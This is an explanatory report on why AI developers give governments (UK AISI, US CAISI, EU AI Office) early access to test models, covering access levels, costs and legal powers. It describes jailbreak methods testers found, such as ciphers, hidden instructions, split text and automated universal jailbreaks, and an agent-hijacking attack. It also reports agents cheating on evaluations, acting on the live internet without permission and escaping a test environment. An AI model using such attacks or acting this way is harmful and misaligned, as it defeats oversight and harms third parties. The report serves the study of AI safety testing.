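# Why AI developers choose particular governments to test models before release, and what governments learn

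## What is pre-release testing by governments, and who does it?

In pre-release testing, also called pre-deployment testing, someone outside the company that developed an AI model evaluates it before it becomes generally available. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable at the time. The two main bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They get most of their access to models through voluntary agreements with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

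OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a recent case. AISI already had a version of the model when OpenAI released it in mid-November 2026, as OpenAI confirmed in a statement reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, an article from the Turkish public broadcaster's TRT Haber. AISI ran the model on Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network used to measure how well a person or model can attack it. AISI usually plants a chain of weaknesses in its ranges for the attacker to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy. The network imitates that of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The model had to start from one machine, without credentials for the company's domains, and recover the password hash of an administrator account in the research domain.

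GPT-6.2 Astra managed this in every completed run, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. In the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI warned that the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards on, as in public deployment.

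Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop a model from giving dangerous help, and a jailbreak is a way to get that help despite them. Early access is permission to use or study a model before its general release, on agreed terms. A voluntary agreement, often a memorandum of understanding, grants this access without a basis in statute. A testing body has a statutory footing if legislation provides for it, but the legislation does not necessarily let it demand access. A developer's home government is that of the country where the company is based, which is the United States for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

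Governments test both AI models and the systems built around them, and a finding about one may not apply to the other. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines the model as the trained network and the system as the application around it, including its interface, data sources and safety filters.

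### The steps of a test

The developer and the testing body first agree on terms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency that houses CAISI, outlines the American terms in its announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment after release, joint research and information sharing, and they support testing in classified environments. British arrangements vary in form. AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 announced a collaboration with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities, safeguard testing and societal resilience.

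The version of a model that a government tests may differ from the one the public later uses. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at different stages of training, and the tester may receive one of these. In 2025, for instance, AISI examined a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment, meaning behaviour contrary to what its developer or users intend.

Testers need different versions of a model depending on what they want to learn. To measure what a model can do, they need a version that refuses as little as possible, because refusals can hide its abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's results on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical obstacles in making biological threats. The model scored about 63% when refusals counted as failures and 90% when they counted as successes. The expert baseline was 80%, so whether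 the model scored above or below the experts depended entirely on how refusals were counted. A "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse, removes much of this doubt. To find out whether safeguards hold, testers need a version with the safeguards in place. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested GPT-6 Astra before release, received both kinds.

Access has to be secure for both the developer and the tester. Hurel and colleagues list model theft, manipulation, accidental exposure and stolen credentials among the dangers to a developer that lets outsiders in. The tester has to worry about what the model may do. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that in one AISI cyber exercise in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI described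 changes to the security of its evaluations that October.

The test runs are largely automatic. In a cyber test, AISI gives an AI agent a task, such as finding a protected piece of data, and the agent works on it alone over many steps. Testers repeat the task, since a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They also have to choose how much computing the agent may use, and AISI found that raising this limit changed the capability it measured. Someone must then check how the agent reached its result, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in 2026. Other kinds of assessment need other methods. Hurel and colleagues distinguish tests of dangerous capabilities from tests of propensity (whether a model deceives or sabotages, for example), tests of safeguards, and studies of how far a model helps a malicious person carry out a harmful task.

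The tester reports privately to the developer, which may fix what the tester found. The best-documented American example concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and websites on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's team understand the system's architecture, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it first thought useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which hostile content takes over an agent's instructions, and produced an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

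OpenAI credits rapid exchanges with its government testers for resolving related vulnerabilities. But it says CAISI was testing a released product, so in this case early access helped lead to a discovery made after the public already had the system.

Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides whether to release the model. AISI says it supports companies' safety-related decisions. OpenAI's leadership determined that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were sufficient for a public launch, with a recommendation from an internal Safety Advisory Group. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it said it had put stricter protections around high-risk cyber help and required an additional security review for wider access. It is unclear whether AISI's results prompted any of these measures.

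Governments publish test results at the end of the process, if at all. AISI published the Zero Energy results about two weeks after the model's release, and TRT Haber reported that the prime minister had them before the public did. CAISI's evaluations include models that were still unreleased when NIST announced the total in May 2026.

### What the testers can see

Testers can have very different kinds of access to a model, which Hurel and colleagues divide into three levels. They were writing about private evaluators, with support from Google, but the levels fit government testers well enough.

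Black-box access, the lowest level, lets the tester send prompts to the model through an interface and read the answers. This exposes little of the developer's intellectual property, but the tester can try only so many prompts and may misjudge why the model behaved as it did. Grey-box access adds some access to the model's internals, such as the raw chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers), the probabilities the model assigned to possible words, or the ability to train the model further on chosen data. White-box access extends to the weights (the numbers produced by training that in effect are the model), architecture, training data and full documentation.

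Reduced safeguards are independent of this scheme, because a developer can offer a helpful-only model through an ordinary interface without revealing its internals. The public evidence is strongest for this kind of special access. NIST states that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. AISI had such versions for Zero Energy. Its July 2026 exercise covered seven models, and the two whose agents took the unsanctioned actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ran in configurations that neither company sold.

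There is less evidence about testers' access to a model's visible reasoning. Reading a model's chain of thought can help a tester see why an attack failed, or notice that the model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's own staff could read it when they attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, but the company says external interfaces do not offer this information. Four private red-teaming firms, which attack systems to find their weak points, received less information through a testing interface that showed at which stage the safeguards had blocked a request. AISI and NIST do not mention raw reasoning in their general descriptions of the access they get.

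There is a little more information about governments' access to technical documents. CAISI learned enough about ChatGPT Agent to understand its architecture, and AISI says its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' development approaches. Neither statement specifies which documents were shared.

Neither AISI nor NIST mentions receiving the weights of closed models, which the public can use only through the developer's interface. A tester with the weights could run and alter a model without the developer's help, but would also become a target for thieves. Open-weight models don't raise this problem because anyone can download them. AISI has tested several, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

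The EU's written rules go further. Signatories to its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving independent external evaluators sufficient access to their models, including internal components and versions without safeguards where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that the code does not define what appropriate access means in practice. Because the commitment concerns independent evaluators, it does not determine what access the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, receives.

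### The testing bodies

AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office differ most in their legal position. AISI is a research organisation inside a government department and is not a regulator. CAISI is part of an agency best known for measurement and technical standards. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it. The AI Office has supervisory powers under a statute.

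| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Research organisation in the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Part of NIST, in the US Department of Commerce; no permanent legal standing as of May 2026 | European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act |
| Power to compel access | None; relies on voluntary agreements | None under its agreements with developers, which are voluntary | Yes, under the AI Act |
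| Subjects tested | Cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, alignment, human control of AI, autonomy, influence on people | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, other national security matters, rival countries' AI systems | Systemic risks of general-purpose models; the Act also obliges developers to evaluate these themselves |
| Publication practice | Reports on named models, research papers and a survey of trends | Some results, including joint reports with AISI; a running total of evaluations | Rules and guidance for developers; not known for reports on individual models |

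AISI covers a broader range of subjects than CAISI, including some not obviously connected with attackers, such as whether a model would evade attempts to control it. CAISI's work focuses more on national competition. NIST says the May 2026 agreements should give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition", and CAISI's mandate since 2025 includes looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in AI systems from adversary countries.

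### From Bletchley to the 2026 agreements

Government testing in its present form dates from the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there declared that evaluating AI systems' capabilities and risks should be a key part of AI governance. In a non-binding statement, a smaller group of governments and leading developers also backed testing new models before and after release. The UK set up AISI that year as the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2024 it reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing, though not all developers gave it access to their models right away.

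The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, in 2023. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access to models. The American institute had no agreements with the companies until August 2024, when it reached them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. These agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The two institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December.

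Both institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the UK government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name and announced that the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons development, cyber-attacks and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, a newsletter issue from that week, presented the change mostly as an attempt to please the new Trump administration, but also as a return to the gravest risks. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the institute still took seriously the risk of losing control over very capable systems. Also in February, Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, said that the government would make the voluntary agreements mandatory. In September AISI and OpenAI still described their work together as voluntary.

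The US institute became CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with using national security as a pretext for regulation. Tom's Hardware judged that the institute's core work, evaluating frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, stayed largely the same, and its continued partnership with OpenAI supports this. Its role in government changed more, because Lutnick made it the primary point of contact for companies that want the US government to test commercial AI systems.

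On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the administration's priorities, so five leading American developers now gave it early access. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, but did not list the models or say how many tests took place before release. AISI counts systems rather than evaluations, and says it researched more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. One system may go through several evaluations, so comparing the two totals does not establish which institute has tested more.

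CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several US government agencies. Evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. A developer that gives CAISI access to a model may therefore also be giving access to specialists from other agencies, some of them perhaps working in a classified setting. The US government's role in testing has grown since, with an executive order in June 2026 and a voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August. The White House had not released the framework's text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

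## What does a developer gain and risk by sharing a model early?

A developer that shares a model early gets publicly funded experts to look for flaws in its safeguards, and some of those experts know things about weapons and cyber threats that companies do not. The companies and the institutes have documented both benefits. Three other possible benefits are mostly inferred from the companies' interests: more trust from customers, a better position when governments award contracts, and a stronger argument against tougher regulation. The developer gives up staff time and some control over its model and its reputation, and other governments may ask for the same access.

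### The 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic

Most of the public evidence comes from two posts the companies published on 12 September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company's work with the institutes began as consultations and grew over about a year into regular access at several stages of model development. Much of the testing concerned Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks. The institutes attacked this system on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

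Anthropic gave the testers several early versions of the classifiers, along with models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. This let testers develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. The company also shared the design of its safeguards, the weaknesses it knew about, and its content policies, including specific prohibited requests. Testers could see the classifiers' scores for their attempts, so they knew right away whether a change to an attack had helped.

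The testers found several kinds of flaw, some before release and some after. Hidden instructions and false annotations could get harmful material past early classifiers, and Anthropic patched these flaws. Ciphers and substituted characters disguised harmful requests, and Anthropic improved its detection of these disguises. The testers also split harmful text into pieces that looked harmless. Later they built a system that automatically refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, a single method that works across many harmful requests. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published the post.

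The testers built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in ways that Anthropic's standard detection missed. Anthropic restructured its safeguard architecture to address the whole class of weakness behind the jailbreak, rather than block only that attack. The company did not say which institute found the jailbreak, whether the affected system was already public, or what the redesign cost.

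OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a separate project with each institute. From May 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent (released in July) and GPT-5 (released in August). OpenAI provided prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance, and the chains of thought of the models that monitor conversations for dangerous content. It switched off some protections so AISI could probe others separately, and stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts.

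AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds, with AISI attacking the safeguards and OpenAI strengthening them before the next attack. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by re-engineering the product and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or training its classifiers further. Several flaws in the product's configuration let malicious content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. OpenAI says AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. A universal attack on the full system by then required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the attacker was developing it.

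In its project, CAISI developed the agent-hijacking attack on ChatGPT Agent, using ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws behind it. OpenAI fixed those flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

Press coverage made the access sound broader than it was. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that the companies had also shared training data, which neither company lists among the things it shared. By contrast, a New York Times report, reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), says AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained.

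Everyone who has described this work had reason to present it as a success. NIST credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies' posts for details, as does AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Still, Anthropic had little to gain from inventing the redesign, since reporting it meant admitting a serious weakness in the earlier design. Early tests can also find very little. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that AISI's pre-release test of Google's Gemini Ultra found no significant risks beyond those already known.

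### Did AISI find more than a dozen biological-weapons flaws in GPT-5?

A later article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) states that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before release. OpenAI's own documents support only part of this account.

The number matches the count of vulnerability reports in OpenAI's post, but that count combines work on the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, without a breakdown. OpenAI says it made different kinds of fixes in response to the reports, but it does not say it fixed everything before releasing GPT-5.

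OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's testing and safeguards, contradicts CEPA on the timing. OpenAI reports in the card that AISI found multiple ways past the model's built-in refusals, but a separate monitor flagged the content this produced. One jailbreak got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card.

CEPA also overstates the danger. Whether the answers from a jailbreak would be enough to make a weapon depends on the model's knowledge and the user's skill. AISI had inside information and faced no threat of a ban, whereas OpenAI expected that anyone else who tried to develop the same jailbreak would trigger many warnings and eventually lose their account.

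CEPA's claim would fit ChatGPT Agent better. Its system card describes four rounds of testing and patching, which began on the older o3 model with an earlier set of protections. The testers found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven but had not yet given AISI the updated system for further testing, so the card includes no outside confirmation that the patches worked.

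Confirming that safeguards worked was a problem again in 2026. AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

A flaw that testers find too late for one model can still help with the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company checks the new model against jailbreaks found in previous testing periods, but it does not say how many of those came from governments.

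### Expertise, trust, contracts and regulation

Anthropic values government testers for their knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). In its post, OpenAI also cites metrology, the science of measurement. Governments also have classified information, which companies cannot get by hiring their own biologists and hackers.

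Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads, to develop a classifier that detects nuclear misuse. Anthropic said the government contributed knowledge of the subject and the company contributed technical skill. The company has run the classifier on real Claude conversations, where early data suggested that it worked well, and said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This is good evidence that government expertise is useful to a developer, but weaker evidence that early access is, because the partnership produced a safeguard rather than a test of an unreleased model.

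The public pays for much of this help. AISI has £360 million in government funding, and CAISI will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star. TIME observed that AISI could be seen as a taxpayer-funded helper to several multibillion-dollar companies.

There is less evidence that sharing a model early increases trust. OpenAI gives trust as a motive, saying that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust in our systems". Anthropic names AISI and CAISI among its external evaluators on its page about voluntary commitments. In the TechRadar article *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI*, Schwartz argued that a government stamp of approval would help OpenAI with public trust, and that the company would not want a competitor to get one first. None of these sources shows that customers have bought more as a result. AISI also does not issue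 stamps of approval. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to rule out all risks.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that giving the US government early access to a model can give a company an advantage in winning government contracts, and that official status as a trusted partner may be worth money. This is an inference by outside analysts, and RUSI does not point to a contract that a company won because it had shared a model. The inference is plausible, because several developers want national security work and Washington has ways to press those that hold back.

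OpenAI has connected testing with regulation more openly. It wants a single national safety regime, with the federal government leading the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, because it says no state can fully replicate the expertise and resources required. A company that already works with CAISI can make this case more easily, and would probably prefer one federal tester to a separate one in each state. That doesn't prove OpenAI shared its models for this reason. Its proposal would still include rules for developers, since OpenAI suggests incorporating the approaches of existing state laws into federal legislation.

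### What sharing costs

Government testing clearly took a lot of staff time at OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither has published how many hours it spent. OpenAI's teams met with AISI's about once a week for months and built custom configurations in response to AISI's results. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the institutes during critical phases. Staff also have to sort through the findings. In a separate exercise, OpenAI had 16 outside specialists attack ChatGPT Agent, and only 16 of their 179 submissions exceeded the company's thresholds for biological risk.

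Testing before release can also slow a launch. The nonprofit METR took three weeks to evaluate GPT-5 for risks from autonomous behaviour, although a developer can continue other launch work during such an evaluation. A government may also ask for a delay. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for the US government and then, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI does not say whether test results prompted the request. Its 2025 work with AISI avoided some of this pressure because it was not tied to a single launch.

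Outsiders with access to a model may leak or misuse it. Hurel and colleagues warn that, besides theft, someone could use outside access to reconstruct a model's capabilities, or keep that access after the evaluation ends. They find that developers restrict access because of these worries, leaving evaluators without the information they need. A government tester with the same access as a private one could cause the same harms.

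Developers have also accepted limits on how closely they can watch a government tester. TIME reports that in AISI's early days, British officials feared that companies might observe the tests and adjust their models to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of AISI's tests on their servers or make individual testers identify themselves, and AISI agreed not to enter classified information. This protected the tests but made it harder for a company to notice if someone misused AISI's access.

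Another danger is that models may act on the live internet without permission during a test, as agents did in AISI's cyber exercise of July 2026. AISI had left the internet connected and had disabled the models' cyber classifiers. According to OpenAI (2026), two of the 19 events that AISI identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed, registered accounts with outside services, and made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet, though the setup did not work. AISI detected the activity on 28 July, contained it within about an hour, and told OpenAI on 3 August.

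AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that testers chose these permissive conditions deliberately. The danger is therefore hard to remove without making the tests less informative. Private testing carries the same danger. OpenAI disclosed at the same time that a model had broken into a real website because Irregular, a private testing firm, had misconfigured the test environment. OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access and reduced safeguards.

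A more ordinary risk is that a government institute will publish unfavourable results. The Star reported that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini. In a joint test, British and American testers found they could "routinely" get around the safeguards of a version of Claude. The two countries' institutes keep much of their work private, which limits the damage to developers. When AISI staff showed reporters how they could get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, The New York Times agreed not to name the system.

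A worrying test result can also help a developer advertise its model. AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. Customers who hear that a model is very good at hacking also learn that it is very capable, so some developers may not mind such publicity, although a report that a jailbreak took only six hours to develop would not help them in this way.

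The developer also has to consider that other governments may ask for the same access. In 2023 the British government requested the weights of the leading companies' models. TIME reported that the companies considered this out of the question, partly because giving weights to one government would invite requests from many others, democratic or not. The government dropped the request once it was clear it could run its tests through a chat interface. Officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake, though Irving has not ruled out asking again.

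Ordinary testing sets a weaker precedent than handing over weights, but many governments could cite it. CEPA counts ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, including the UK, and says that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes. It warns of a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes. RUSI says that without a common standard, each company has to negotiate its terms alone.

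Executives' statements at the time give only indirect evidence that they worried about repeated testing by several governments. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed to give one government, Britain's, access to models before release. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, warned that AI policies could fragment unless governments found a common approach to regulation, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. He was talking about laws such as the EU AI Act, not tests, but repeated testing would raise a similar problem because a company would have to satisfy several authorities with different demands.

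### Why each extra tester adds less

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a developer might accept one or two government testers but resist a fifth. Suppose that a model has 100 flaws, that each tester independently has a 60% chance of finding each flaw, and that supporting each tester takes 60 days of the developer's staff time. One tester finds 60 flaws on average. A second also finds 60 on average, but only 24 of them are new. With *n* testers, the expected share of flaws found is 1 − 0.4ⁿ.

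| Testers | Share of flaws found | New flaws from the last tester added | Total cost in staff days | Staff days per new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| 2 | 84% | 24 | 120 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 93.6% | 9.6 | 180 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 97.4% | 3.8 | 240 | 15.6 |

Each additional tester adds the same burden for the developer but brings less benefit. The third tester might still be worth having if one of the ten or so new flaws it finds could lead to a catastrophe. It might be worth having for the public even when it isn't for the company, because the company would not bear all of the harm.

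Real testers are not independent in this way because they know many of the same published attack methods and tend to find the same easy flaws first. A second tester is therefore less useful than the table suggests. AISI and CAISI work together closely, and the more testers share results, the less a developer gains from having each repeat the work. The developer has usually done a lot of searching too. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

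Secret knowledge has the opposite effect. If only someone with classified knowledge of weapons could recognise ten of the 100 flaws, any number of testers without it would miss all ten. A single government specialist could then be worth more than a third or fourth general tester, even if the general tester was better at finding flaws overall.

Results varied among the groups that tested GPT-5. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 80 hours attacking the model over one week and found no jailbreak that beat every layer of protection and still produced good answers, whereas AISI found a way past every layer. Nineteen specialists with doctorates in biology reported 46 possible jailbreaks after about 380 hours of work. Only three contained specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for making weapons, and its monitor would have blocked those. Participants on the testing platform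 Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts, and just under 1% of them produced a high-quality jailbreak report.

AISI's staff had been working on OpenAI's safeguards since May and had inside information about them, so their success doesn't prove that they were more skilled. After their 2025 projects, OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can yield more than one-off tests before release, and Anthropic found that outside teams uncover more complex flaws as they get to know a system. A developer may therefore gain more from another round with a tester that already knows its safeguards than from a first round with a new one.

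## Do developers avoid testers that can also regulate them?

Developers have good reason to tell more to a tester that cannot punish them, but there is little direct evidence that they do. The best-known European dispute over access, over Anthropic's Mythos 5, has several plausible causes besides the tester's regulatory power. AISI has also lacked access to some models, despite having no power over the companies that made them.

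Developers may have reason to avoid testers that can also regulate them. A useful test requires the kind of openness OpenAI and Anthropic showed in their 2025 projects with the institutes, and it produces a detailed record of a product's flaws. A regulator could use that record to fine the company or stop a release, whereas the worst AISI can do is publish it. A cautious company might therefore give a regulator only what the law requires and be more open with AISI.

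However, a tester without legal powers sees only what developers choose to show it. A company can withhold its most worrying model, or hand it over too late for much testing, and the tester can only complain. Legal powers set a minimum level of access, which matters most for companies that would otherwise refuse.

Invented figures show how both arguments can be right. Suppose a developer knows of a flaw, and a tester's help with it would be worth $5 million. If telling a regulator carries a 10% chance of a $100 million fine, the expected cost is $10 million, so the developer keeps quiet. It would tell a tester that could not fine it. Now suppose the regulator has a 20% chance of finding the flaw by itself, and would fine the developer $100 million for hiding it. Silence now costs $20 million on average and disclosure a net $5 million, so the developer discloses. With these figures, disclosure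 is the better choice whenever the regulator's chance of finding the flaw exceeds 5%. The power to fine therefore discourages disclosure mainly when the regulator is unlikely to find flaws by itself.

### What EU law lets the AI Office demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office ask developers for documents and information. Each request must include its legal basis, purpose, deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

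The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model in two situations. The Office may check whether the developer is obeying the Act if the information it gathered under Article 91 is not enough. It may also investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work and can request access to the model through an ordinary interface or by other means, including source code. A developer that fails to provide access can face a fine.

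The European Commission's more detailed *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* followed in July 2026. Under it, the Commission may request access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also order a developer to switch off logs that would track the Commission's tests. Britain had to negotiate that protection from logging, and it dropped its own request for weights.

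A bad result can lead the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the Commission's document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees initial evidence that the developer has broken the law. It has five years to impose a fine, and requesting access to a model restarts that period. A developer's lawyers would have to consider these powers before letting engineers talk as freely with the AI Office as OpenAI's did with AISI.

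Outside evaluators that depend on a developer for future access might hesitate to volunteer documents for a case against it. Anyone who does so agrees that the Commission may show the documents to the developer or its advisers, subject to protections for confidential material.

The EU's code of practice partly solves this problem. It promises independent evaluators "appropriate access", so a developer can reveal flaws to a tester that cannot fine it. But this does not exclude the regulator entirely, because in its first formal requests the AI Office asked developers about independent external evaluations, among other things.

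### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Act's duties for developers of the most advanced models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the AI Office could only engage informally with developers before that date. The Office used the year to hold "technical compliance dialogues", in which developers told it how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission says it still prefers these dialogues and reserves its formal powers for cases where the talks are not enough.

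Developers were already talking to the AI Office, which would soon be able to fine them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes supervision in this period as very cooperative. Its author, Mätzler, had seen this directly, as a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the Office. The Commission has not published what companies told it, so these talks cannot be compared with the access that AISI received.

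The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, or 29 August, according to Mondaq. Some concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published adequate summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The AI Office used its powers to get answers from these companies after the voluntary approach had failed.

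In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post based on press reports, links the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office reportedly decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

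We would expect this if developers tell regulators as little as they can, but also if a regulator needs more detail than a company puts in an ordinary incident report. OpenAI and Anthropic may have given AISI no more than they gave the Commission about these incidents.

All known uses of the new powers are requests for information, and no Article 92 evaluation has become public. The Office may also lack the staff to carry one out. It employs around 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers that far too few.

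It is also unclear whether the AI Office can demand a model before release. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Office may hear about a model early, but that doesn't necessarily entitle it to test the model. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model enters the market, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. Four EU lawmakers, including Benifei, say this leaves Europeans unprotected.

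The Commission rejects that criticism, but one of its officials, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said that it would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts doubt how far the Commission's powers reach over models that have escaped from tests. If the official's account is right, a developer can usually keep an unreleased model away from the AI Office lawfully. AISI, which has no regulatory powers, may see more models before release than the AI Office, which can impose large fines.

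### Did regulation delay access to Mythos 5?

RUSI makes the most direct claim that developers avoid regulators, saying that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. RUSI names no company and gives no example. Its analysts study access to AI models and may have heard this from developers, but they do not say so. They also wrote before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, so the claim is more about what companies expected from a regulator than how they have dealt with one.

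The wait for Mythos 5 is better documented. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wanted the model. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, has no powers over developers under Articles 91 and 92, and could not fine Anthropic. But the European Commission, which does have those powers, took part in the negotiations, so Anthropic also had to consider a regulator that would soon be able to fine it.

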